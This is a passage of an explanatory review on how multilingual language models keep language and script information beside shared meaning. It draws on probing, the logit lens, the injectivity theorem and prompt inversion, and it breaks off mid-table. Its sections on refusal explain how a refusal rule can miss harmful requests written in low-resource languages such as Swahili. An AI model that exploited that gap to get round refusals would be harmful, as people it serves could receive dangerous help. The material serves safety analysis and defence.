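# Language, script and encoding information that remains beside shared meaning in language models

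## Shared meaning and surface form inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Most current models learn from many languages together and use one set of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for all of them. Engineers do not build in separate parts for French or Hindi. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can study how it handles different ways of writing the same thing by recording its internal states and comparing them.

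A user might ask a language model "How do I boil an egg?" in English, "Ninawezaje kuchemsha yai?" in Swahili, or "अंडा कैसे उबालें?" in Hindi, which uses the Devanagari script. A competent model gives roughly the same instructions each time. The evidence below suggests that much of the processing uses internal states that the three requests share, rather than separate machinery for each language. The model also answers the Swahili question in Swahili, so its states must keep some record of the language until the reply begins.

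The *surface form* of a message is the language, script or encoding it is written in. The same language can be written in different scripts. For example, many Hindi speakers type the question above in Latin letters, as "anda kaise ubalen". An encoding such as Base64 turns any text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that a computer can decode. *Surface-form residue* is the information about surface form that is still recoverable from a model's internal state after the model has represented the meaning.

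### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A word's surface form already matters at this step because it affects how the word is split. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, on common words. Of the words they chose, 55 percent of the French ones were single tokens, compared with only 13 percent of the Russian ones.

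Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. If h(i, j) stands for the hidden state of token i after layer j, then

h(i, j) = h(i, j − 1) + f_j[h(1, j − 1), …, h(i, j − 1)]

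where f_j is the computation of layer j, which takes in the token itself and every token before it. Each layer adds to the state it receives. Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*, and its form has a consequence for the whole subject: whatever an early layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

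### Finding a property in a hidden state

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so geometry can describe what the state contains. A *direction* is an axis in that space along which a property varies. Taking the average hidden state of many French sentences and subtracting the average for their English translations gives a direction that separates French from English text. The same subtraction with harmful and harmless requests gives a *harmfulness direction*. A *refusal direction* influences whether the model refuses. Studies compute it in different ways, and some also subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. One axis may be enough to separate French from English, but telling forty languages apart usually takes a small set of axes, called a *subspace*.

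A *language mean* is the average for one language at one layer. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) use these means to test whether a Spanish sentence is closer to the Spanish mean than to the Portuguese or French mean.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. One might train it on the layer-10 states of a thousand Swahili and a thousand English sentences, then test it on new sentences. If it classifies their language correctly, the states contain that information in an easily readable form. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. In *activation patching*, the experimenter copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. In *steering*, the experimenter alters hidden states while the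 model generates text, usually by adding a vector such as the French-minus-English difference.

Individual numbers in a hidden state seldom represent anything a person would recognise. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE feature*. A feature might be active on French text about any topic, or on mentions of smallness in any language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 540 language-specific features among about two million across the layers of the small model Llama 3.2 1B. Language-specific features, and single neurons that behave like them, are *language-associated units*.

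### Silhouette score, Jaccard overlap and AUC

The *silhouette score* measures how cleanly points fall into groups. Suppose the state for one Swahili sentence lies at an average distance a = 2 from the other Swahili sentences and b = 5 from the nearest other language group. Its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, which gives 3/5, or 0.6. The score for the whole set is the average over all sentences. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, a value near 0 means overlap, and a negative value means that points lie nearer to another group than to their own. One can score the same points twice, grouped once by language and once by content. The *semantic bottleneck* is the layer where the content score exceeds the language score by the most.

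*Jaccard overlap* is the number of members two sets share divided by the total number of distinct members in the two sets. If the English egg question activates 40 features and the Swahili one activates 35, with 25 active for both, the overlap is 25/50, or 0.5. This has to be compared with the overlap between unrelated texts, which also share features for things like question marks.

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUC in both English and Swahili can still fail as a detector in Swahili. It may score every harmful Swahili request above every harmless one, for an AUC of 1, but miss them all because their scores fall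 below a cut-off that works for English requests.

### English in the middle layers

Llama 2 works in many languages, although its training corpus was 89.7 percent English, 0.17 percent German and 0.13 percent Chinese. It might do this by translating everything into English internally. Wendler and colleagues tested this possibility with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final unembedding step to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which tokens rank highest.

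Each prompt had one obvious next word. One prompt lists French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves its translation, 花, blank. Through the first half of the layers, the lens showed nothing sensible. Around the middle, the probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese character replaced it only in the last few layers. In the 80-layer model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70.

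Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because so much of the model's training data was English. They do not go as far as saying that the model thinks in English. They also measured how closely hidden states align with the output vocabulary, and on their scale the figure stayed at around 20 percent until layer 70, when it rose to about 30. Much of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that the lens does not detect, and they suggest that those directions can hold context and information about the target language. A low reading for Chinese at layer 50 is thus little evidence about whether language information remains, because the model may well have stored "answer in Chinese" in those directions. The tasks were single-word exercises on one family of models, with a first check on Mistral-7B,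 which is from another family.

Later comparisons tie the effect to the mix of languages in the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 2 with two models for Japanese: Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90 percent Japanese, and LLM-jp, trained on equal parts English and Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Llama 2 passed through English and Swallow through a mixture of the two languages, while in LLM-jp English almost vanished when the whole task was in Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers leaned towards Japanese when it was asked for Chinese and towards English when it was asked for French. The paper also found that switching from the internal language to the output language changed only a small number of dimensions while the meaning held steady, an early hint that language and meaning might be separable. *Do Multilingual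 LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also links reliance on English to how multilingual a model is. Of the models it examined, Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual, routed the most words through English, while the more multilingual Aya-23-35B routed fewer.

### The three-phase account

This work led to a standard picture, which *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026) describes as an understanding phase, a thinking phase and a generation phase. Early layers process the input as written, combining tokens into words and identifying what the words mean in their language. In the middle layers, states are grouped more by content. Late layers prepare words in the output language.

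Studies using different methods have found this pattern. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared hidden states for the same exam questions in English and in Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. Similarity rose steeply in the early layers, held through the middle and fell at the end. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same convergence and later divergence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used auxiliary networks to break Llama 3.2 1B's computation into features. It found the pattern in translation and also in prompts such as "The best dish is...", where a sensible answer depends on the language of the question.

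The phases are a matter of degree, though, and the results depend on the method used. The SAE study of the same small model found language-specific features mostly in the middle and late layers, and features shared by 9 to 15 languages mostly in the early and middle layers. By this measure, the early layers look less tied to surface form than the account predicts.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

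The broadest case for shared content comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They borrow the name from a theory of the brain in which a central hub joins meaning from sight, hearing and other senses. Their claim about models is an inequality. Let M(w) be the hidden state for an English sentence, M(w′) the state for its Chinese translation and M(u′) the state for an unrelated Chinese sentence. Then

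sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u′))

where sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. On 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs the inequality held clearly in the middle layers of four models. Two of these were English-dominant, one was Chinese-dominant (Baichuan-2), and one, BLOOM, had no dominant language. The logit lens gave matching results on ordinary Wikipedia text. English-dominant models passed through English on the way to Chinese, Baichuan-2 passed through Chinese on the way to English, and BLOOM showed no clear intermediate language even though its translations lay close together. A shared space, then, does not require a pivot language.

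Wu and colleagues found similar effects for program code, images and sound, and then intervened to test whether the shared space affects the model's output. Their evidence is strong for code but weak for languages. Adding the difference between the vectors for the English words "start" and "end" to one hidden state made Llama 2 rewrite a one-argument Python call as a two-argument call in up to 67 percent of 159 cases. When they used the English words "Good" and "Bad" to steer Spanish and Chinese text towards positive or negative sentiment, the average sentiment score shifted by at most 0.017, which is less than the spread of 0.02 to 0.03 between random seeds, although they judged the steering successful.

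Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. It also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found weaker sharing for *low-resource languages*, which have little text in the training data. Studies differ on where to divide these from *high-resource languages*.

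The inequality can hold even if the hub retains language information, because both of the sentences it compares with the English one are Chinese. For example, on a plane with content on the horizontal axis and language on the vertical axis, the English egg question could be at (0, 0), its Chinese translation at (0, 3), an English question about trains at (1, 0) and the Chinese version of that at (1, 3). The English egg question is 3 units from its translation and about 3.16 from the Chinese train question, so the hub condition holds (with distance in place of cosine). But its nearest neighbour is the English train question, one unit away. Real hidden states can have both properties, and Martins and Dunn found that translated sentences still cluster by language in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B.

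### How models learn to refuse

A model trained only to predict text does not consistently decline harmful requests, so developers train it further on examples of how an assistant should answer. In one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each request comes with a preferred and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built such data for 12 European languages, with more than 4,000 pairs in each and a refusal always as the preferred answer. Data in so many languages is rare, and they cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives several reasons why data in other languages is hard to produce. Native speakers willing to do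 such sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit, human testers seldom cover small languages at scale, machine translation misses what is locally dangerous, and the models that could generate the data often refuse because the content is harmful by design. Most refusal examples are therefore in English or a handful of other languages. When they are all in English, a model that learns to refuse harmful meaning in any language fits them as well as one that learns to refuse it only in English.

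The language of a model's reply should depend on the form of the request, but the boiling time it gives for an egg should depend only on the request's meaning. Most people would say the same about whether it refuses. If the hidden states contain both form and meaning, which one does a given behaviour depend on?

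## Theory: why surface form persists and when it can change a decision

A refusal can depend on the language of a request only if information about the language reaches the layers that produce the refusal. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same hidden state, so some trace of the wording almost always reaches the end of the network. The theorem does not establish whether that trace is large enough to affect a decision.

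### The injectivity theorem

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9. Several parts of a language model also seem not to be injective. Normalisation, for example, rescales each hidden state, so states that differ only in scale come out nearly identical. Many researchers therefore assumed that models lose details of the input.

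Nikolaou and colleagues looked instead at the function from whole prompts to the final hidden state of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. Let r(s; θ) be that state for prompt s and parameters θ, and let θ_T be the parameters after T steps of training. Then, with probability 1,

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T).

The result applies to models that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with sharp corners. The starting parameters must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, which move the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, with step sizes between 0 and 1. "Probability 1" refers to the random choice of starting parameters,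 so someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding (the list of numbers with which a token enters the network).

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Since every component is analytic, D is too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One parameter setting with D above zero is therefore enough to show that D is not zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, leaving the last state as the token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head, a component that moves information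 between positions, to take almost all of its input from the first mismatch. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of making these two prompts collide. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, the same holds for all pairs at once.

The probability that the parameters lie in the collision set stays at zero after any finite number of gradient steps. Each step stretches and bends the parameter space, but except on a set of parameters with zero volume, it cannot flatten a region with volume onto a surface with none.

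The egg question in English and the egg question in Swahili are different sequences of tokens, so their final states differ, and each state belongs to only one prompt. Anything that can be worked out from the tokens can therefore, in principle, be worked out from the state, including the prompt's language, its script and even a stray capital letter, if the tokeniser preserves it. The theorem also covers untrained networks with random parameters. It holds both for a model that refuses consistently in forty languages and for one that refuses only in English, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

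### Collision tests and recovery of the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the result on models from six families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories. They sampled 100,000 prompts, mostly English text and computer code, and compared all roughly 5 billion pairs of states. No pair came within their collision threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end. The team then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models.

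Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs the prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. Because each state depends only on the current token and those before it, the algorithm can work from left to right. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until the resulting state matches the observed one, then does the same for each later token. The number of trials is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size, and a guided search needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. According to the theorem, the last state alone also determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that harder problem to future work.

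Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried another kind of search on GPT-2 small. At each position they adjusted a free vector until the model produced a state close to the target, then looked for a real token near that vector. They recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token English prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 percent with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Most of the errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT made no errors on the 100 prompts used to compare the two methods, so the hidden states did contain the information needed to identify these tokens, but the free-vector search recovered it less reliably.

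### How small the difference can be

Two distinct states can be too close together for the difference to affect the model's answer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated. Under certain assumptions about how the model represents position, the distance between the two final states shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length the stored states are identical and the model must give both sequences the same answer. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, whose proof assumes exact real numbers.

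von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a simple rule for how much disturbance the states can tolerate. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two of them can meet. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per number and found no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts became indistinguishable, mostly in the deeper layers. Translations of a sentence usually differ in nearly all their tokens, so rounding seems more likely to erase a small edit than a change of language.

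*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to the model's output, so that different prompts, including the same request in two languages, almost surely give different probabilities for the next token. The difference can be too small to matter. For example, a rise in the probability of refusal from 0.9900000 to 0.9900001 changes nothing for the user. Saying that a behaviour *uses* surface form should therefore mean that surface form makes a noticeable difference to it.

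### Present, readable and used

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94 percent of a set of GPT-2 prompts exactly from their hidden states, but says that how the recoverable information relates to the directions the model uses for prediction is still an open question. Claims about language information in hidden states are easier to judge if we distinguish whether the information is present, whether it is linearly readable, and whether the model uses it in a given behaviour.

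Information is *present* if some procedure, however complicated, can recover it, and *linearly readable* if a linear probe can. Suppose English sentences have hidden states at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Swahili sentences at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two coordinates identifies the language perfectly, since it is positive for English and negative for Swahili. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a cut-off, must misclassify at least one point because the English and Swahili points have the same average, (0, 0).

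A probe can also score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, in which researchers give words random labels and train the probe again. If it learns the random labels just as well, its success on the real ones is weak evidence of how the model organises language.

Whether a behaviour *uses* the information is a causal question. The same paper describes a method by Elazar and colleagues that finds the direction a probe reads, removes it from the hidden states, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. The change can be surprisingly small. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true, and broke it down into SAE features. The features most important to the probe overlapped by only about 12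 percent with those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Switching off features important to both flipped the answer in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features.

A model can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the states at image positions containing objects influenced the final count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the states at those positions, but they no longer influenced the answer. So a probe that identifies Swahili with 99 percent accuracy does not show that refusal depends on Swahili, and a probe that fails does not rule it out.

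### A refusal rule with a language penalty

Imagine a model whose hidden states have just two coordinates, harm and language. A harmful English request is at (1, 0) and a harmful Swahili request at (1, 1). A harmless English request is at (0, 0) and a harmless Swahili one at (0, 1). The model computes

score = harm − 0.6 × language

and refuses when the score is above 0.5. The harmful English request scores 1.0 and the model refuses it. The harmful Swahili request scores 0.4, so the model answers it. Nothing is wrong with the model's representation of harm, which is 1 in both languages and perfectly readable. The fault lies in how the refusal rule combines harm with language.

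Language also lowers the score of the harmless Swahili request, from 0 to −0.6, but the model would have answered that request anyway. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) explain in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* that, in general, a refusal rule can give two translations different scores and still make the same decision about both, as long as the scores stay on the same side of the threshold. If the penalty in the example were 0.4, the harmful Swahili request would score 0.6 and the model would refuse it. The dependence on language would then not show up in tests with flagrant requests, but it would with milder ones. The model would refuse a request with a harm value of 0.8 in English, where it scores 0.8, but answer it in Swahili, where it scores 0.4.

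Either of two simple changes fixes the original model. Removing the language coordinate gives both harmful requests a score of 1 and both harmless ones a score of 0. Lowering the threshold for Swahili from 0.5 to −0.1 offsets the 0.6 penalty, so the model refuses the harmful Swahili request, which scores 0.4, and still answers the harmless one, which scores −0.6.

Removing language is easy here because the harm and language axes are perpendicular, but in a real model they may not be. For a weighted sum to ignore language completely, its weights must be perpendicular to every direction along which language moves the hidden state. If the harm direction makes an angle φ with the space spanned by those directions, the weights must grow by a factor of 1/sin φ to measure harm at full strength, which amplifies noise by the same factor. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested this on synthetic data with identical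 refusal scores but different angles. At about 48 degrees the factor was 1.35, and a rule that ignored language completely classified 99.99 percent of cases correctly. At about 0.6 degrees the factor was 91.59 and accuracy fell to 52.16 percent, close to guessing. If the harm direction lies entirely within the language space, no weighted sum can measure harm without also being affected by language.

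Their one test on real data used a multilingual sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector and does not refuse requests. They scored 300 professionally translated sentences against a harmless English query. Completely removing the language differences made scores less consistent across translations of new sentences, and a more cautious correction improved consistency by only 7 percent in the languages used to choose it and 13 percent in three others. This was a small trial on a single score, but it suggests that deleting the language coordinate will often be harder than it looks in the example.

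### Additive shift and weakened meaning

A model can fail on Swahili requests without paying any attention to language. Suppose that the score is simply the harm coordinate, but that the model has seen too little Swahili to understand the request properly and represents its harm at 0.45. The score is below 0.5, so the model answers. Someone who tests only harmful requests sees the same failure as before. The harmless requests tell the two models apart:

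| Request | Score with language penalty | Score with weakened Swahili meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful English | 1.0 (refuses) | 1.0 (refuses) |
| Harmful Swahili | 0.4 (answers) | 0.45 (answers) |
| Harmless English | 0 (answers) | 0 (answers) |
| Harmless Swahili | −0.6 (answers) | 0 (answers) |

The language penalty is an *additive shift* that lowers every Swahili score by 0.6, whatever the request is about. *Weakened meaning* leaves the harmless score at 0 and shrinks the distance between harmless and harmful scores, so it needs a different repair. Removing the language coordinate has no effect on the model with weakened meaning, because that model never used the coordinate. Lowering its Swahili threshold to −0.1 would make it refuse to explain how to boil an egg, because 0 is above −0.1. A threshold of 0.2 would work in this simplified example, but real scores vary from one request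 to the next, and a narrower gap means more mistakes at any threshold.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, puts numbers on this. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusal. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

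d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The value d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The value c measures reluctance to refuse.

Suppose the scores in the table vary around the values shown with a standard deviation of 0.3. In English, both models refuse about 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, which gives d′ = 3.3 and c = 0. In Swahili, the model with the language penalty refuses 37 percent of harmful requests and the one with weakened meaning refuses 43 percent, a difference that a small test could easily miss. But d′ stays at 3.3 with the penalty and drops to 1.5 with weakened meaning. The reluctance c rises in both models, to 2.0 and 0.9 respectively, so a higher c in Swahili is not by itself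 evidence of a penalty.

Estimating d′ reliably from refusals alone is difficult. With the penalty, the model refuses only about one harmless Swahili request in 8,000. A test with 200 such requests would probably produce no refusals, and d′ could not be calculated because z(0) is infinite. Researchers adjust the rates slightly to avoid this, but the estimate then depends partly on the adjustment. Comparing internal scores avoids the problem, because scores can fall from 0 to −0.6 without any change in the model's behavior. The method also assumes that a change in bias does not affect discriminability. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on judgments by several open models and found that it held approximately.

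Real models can have both faults at once. Ahnouch and Elaachak cite work that has measured shifts in refusal signals between languages, and a shift in harmful requests alone could come from either fault or from a mixture. A simple way to describe the mixture is

Swahili score = a × English score + b

where a below 1 means weakened meaning and b below 0 means an additive shift. With a = 0.7 and b = −0.3, a harmful request falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the same as under the pure penalty, while a harmless one falls from 0 to −0.3.

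Models can also use language in ways that no weighted sum describes. Suppose that a later layer computes

score = harm × (1 − 0.6 × language)

from hidden states in which harm is 1 for both harmful requests. The harmful Swahili request scores 0.4 and the harmless one stays at 0, so the scores look like a case of weakened meaning. But a probe on the earlier hidden states would find harm at full strength, and setting the language coordinate to 0 would bring the refusal back.

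## Probing and distance studies of language identity

The first detailed attempts to separate language from meaning used models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Google trained one such model, Multilingual BERT (mBERT), on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without marking any sentences as translations of each other. mBERT can still translate many single words, so its vectors must relate the languages to one another.

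### A language subspace in mBERT

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, tested the idea that each of the model's word vectors is the sum of two perpendicular parts:

v = v_lang + v_lex

The first part identifies the language, and the second holds the word's meaning regardless of language. To find v_lang they used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to name the language of a vector and then deletes whatever the classifier relied on. If the classifier reads a direction w of length 1, the deletion is

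x → x − (w · x) w

which leaves x with no component along w. A second classifier, trained on the edited vectors, may still find the language in some other direction, so the procedure deletes that one too, and so on. Gonen and colleagues ran 20 rounds on words in 15 languages from transcripts of TED talks. The deleted directions together span what they call the language-identity subspace.

They then clustered the vectors with an algorithm that used no language labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the languages. In the last layer, the match was 80.5 percent for the original vectors, 90.4 percent when they kept only the language-identity subspace, and 11.4 percent when they removed that subspace.

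To check whether deleting the subspace also damaged meaning, the researchers took words in English sentences and looked at the ten words that the model ranked highest for each position. Deleting the subspace from both the hidden states and the output embeddings (the vectors the model uses to score candidate words) cut the share of English words among the ten from 78 to 41 percent. For "mother", the words "father" and "mary" dropped out and the Russian "мать" and Greek "μητερα" came in. The average similarity in meaning between the ten words and the original word fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, so the edit removed much more information about language than about meaning. The top-ranked word was still English in 87 percent of cases, down from 92, so some information about language remained.

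Gonen and colleagues also translated words by arithmetic. They averaged the output embeddings of many words in each language, then subtracted the source language's average from a word and added the target language's. Starting from English, this put the correct translation among the top ten candidates for 46 percent of words, compared with 24 percent when they took the words nearest to the original. Prompting the model with a sentence such as "The word 'dog' in French is:" followed by a blank worked for 70 percent. They conclude that most of the translation information in mBERT is not linear. Even in mBERT, then, an embedding is only approximately the sum of a language part and a meaning part.

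### Subtracting the language mean

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, carried the idea to 88 languages and to all twelve layers of XLM-R, another fill-in-the-blank model. Let μ_A be the language mean of language A at some layer. Subtracting it from a state x gives a centred state

x̃ = x − μ_A

and adding the mean of language B moves the state to where B's states lie:

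x′ = x − μ_A + μ_B

In the earlier example, with language on the vertical axis, the English egg and train questions were at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their Chinese translations were at (0, 3) and (1, 3). The English mean is (0.5, 0) and the Chinese mean is (0.5, 3). Centring moves both egg questions to (−0.5, 0) and both train questions to (0.5, 0), so each question coincides with its translation. Adding the Chinese mean to a centred English question gives the original position of its Chinese translation.

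Real languages could differ in more than their means, because their states might also vary along different directions. To test this, Chang and colleagues found the directions along which each language's states vary most, typically 335 of the 768 available, and used them to define a subspace for that language. They then projected the states of language A onto the subspace of language B and measured how much worse XLM-R became at predicting A's words. Predictions became much worse when B's subspace passed through B's own mean. When they shifted it to pass through A's mean, projection in the middle layers made predictions only moderately worse than projection onto A's own subspace. In layers 6 to 11, the centred subspaces of two languages differed on average by no more than a subspace differs from itself after a five-degree rotation.

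So XLM-R seems to arrange each language's representations in roughly the same way, shifted by that language's mean. The shift affects the output. Chang and colleagues moved states from language A's mean to language B's and projected them onto B's subspace, one layer at a time. On average across layers, the share of predicted tokens in B's vocabulary rose from 10 to 47 percent, while the share in A's fell from 75 to 21 percent. Moving the mean alone also raised B's share substantially.

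They also looked for the axes that best separate the languages. In the middle layers, languages grouped loosely by family, and in the earliest layers and the last one they grouped more by script. The same axes worked almost unchanged from layer 5 to layer 9, so the model's representation of language identity changed little across those layers. Other axes separated nouns from verbs in the same way for every language.

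Of the 88 languages in the sample, 52 were Indo-European, only two were African and none were Native American. Chang and colleagues also warn that a difference between language means may partly reflect topic, because web pages in different languages are about different things.

### Parallel sentences in Llama 3.2 1B

Using translated sentences largely prevents differences in topic from being mistaken for differences in language. Martins and Dunn used 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model that predicts the next word, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens. They then standardised these averages and measured the distance from each sentence to all three language means at each layer.

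Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences were nearest to their own language's mean 98 to 99 percent of the time at layers 1, 8 and 16, and at least 96 percent of the time in the layers between. The share would be about a third if a layer held no language information. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results, with a minimum of 92 percent. The Spanish and Portuguese clusters were closer to each other than to the French one, and those two overlapped slightly more at layer 8 than at layer 16.

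Martins and Dunn next collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of both languages checked them. At most layers these sentences fell between the Spanish and Portuguese clusters. The researchers then put an unambiguous sentence before each one, such as "Il n'y a aucune issue" ("There is no way out") for French, and again averaged the states, excluding the added sentence's tokens. The added context moved the ambiguous sentences, and French context moved them most, although none of them could be French. Their own words had not changed, so the language information in a state must come partly from the preceding text.

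They also report that the model leans towards Spanish when a sentence is ambiguous, but their layer-by-layer results are erratic. The Portuguese mean was nearest for 85 percent of the ambiguous sentences at layer 1, the Spanish mean for 83 percent at layer 4, and the Portuguese mean again for 77 percent at layer 8. At layer 15 the French mean was nearest for every ambiguous sentence and every sentence with Portuguese or Spanish context. The means came from parliamentary speeches and the ambiguous sentences from news stories. A language mean probably reflects style and sentence length as well as language, so it is hard to establish a general preference for Spanish from 70 sentences.

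In their last experiment, they trained a classifier to tell about 200 languages apart, using 5,000 sentences in each. They measured macro F1, which combines how many of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that language, averaged over languages. Macro F1 was 0.91 at layer 1 and 0.88 at its lowest in later layers. Thai, the only language in the set written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi scored between 0.74 and 0.77 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. Script evidently helps the classifier, and topic may too, because the sentences were not translations of one another. They also did not compare the results with those of a classifier given only the tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of the score at layer 8 comes from word identities preserved in the residual stream.

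Martins and Dunn conclude that language, rather than content, is the main factor organising the states in every layer.

### Middle layers organised by content

Other studies describe the middle layers very differently. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* compared English sentences with their translations and with unrelated sentences in the other language. The translations were more similar to the English sentences than the unrelated sentences were, and this difference was clearest in the middle layers. The semantic hub hypothesis predicts this pattern.

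The result for Llama 3.2 1B contrasts most sharply with that of Kompella and Mahajan (2026). In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, they used a probe to identify six languages in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.6 percent at layer 1 to 40 percent at layer 11, then recovered to 96 percent by layer 18. They infer that the middle of the network removes surface language.

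With six languages, guessing gives 17 percent, so 40 percent is still well above chance. The recovery by layer 18 is stronger evidence that language information remained. The model computes every state at layer 18 from the states at layer 11, with no new input in between, so if a probe can identify the language at layer 18, the states at layer 11 must have contained enough information to do so. That information may have been in a form that a linear probe could not read, or at token positions that the probe did not examine. The accuracy curve shows that language became harder to read in the middle of Sarvam-30B, but not that the information disappeared.

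### How both findings can hold

"Organised by language" can mean that a classifier can tell the languages apart, or that language accounts for most of the distance between states. These are different properties, and the egg and train questions can illustrate the difference. Suppose that the gap between English and Chinese is 0.1 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged. The silhouette scores for the four points are then:

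| Gap between languages | Linear probe accuracy | Nearest to own language mean | Silhouette by language | Silhouette by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
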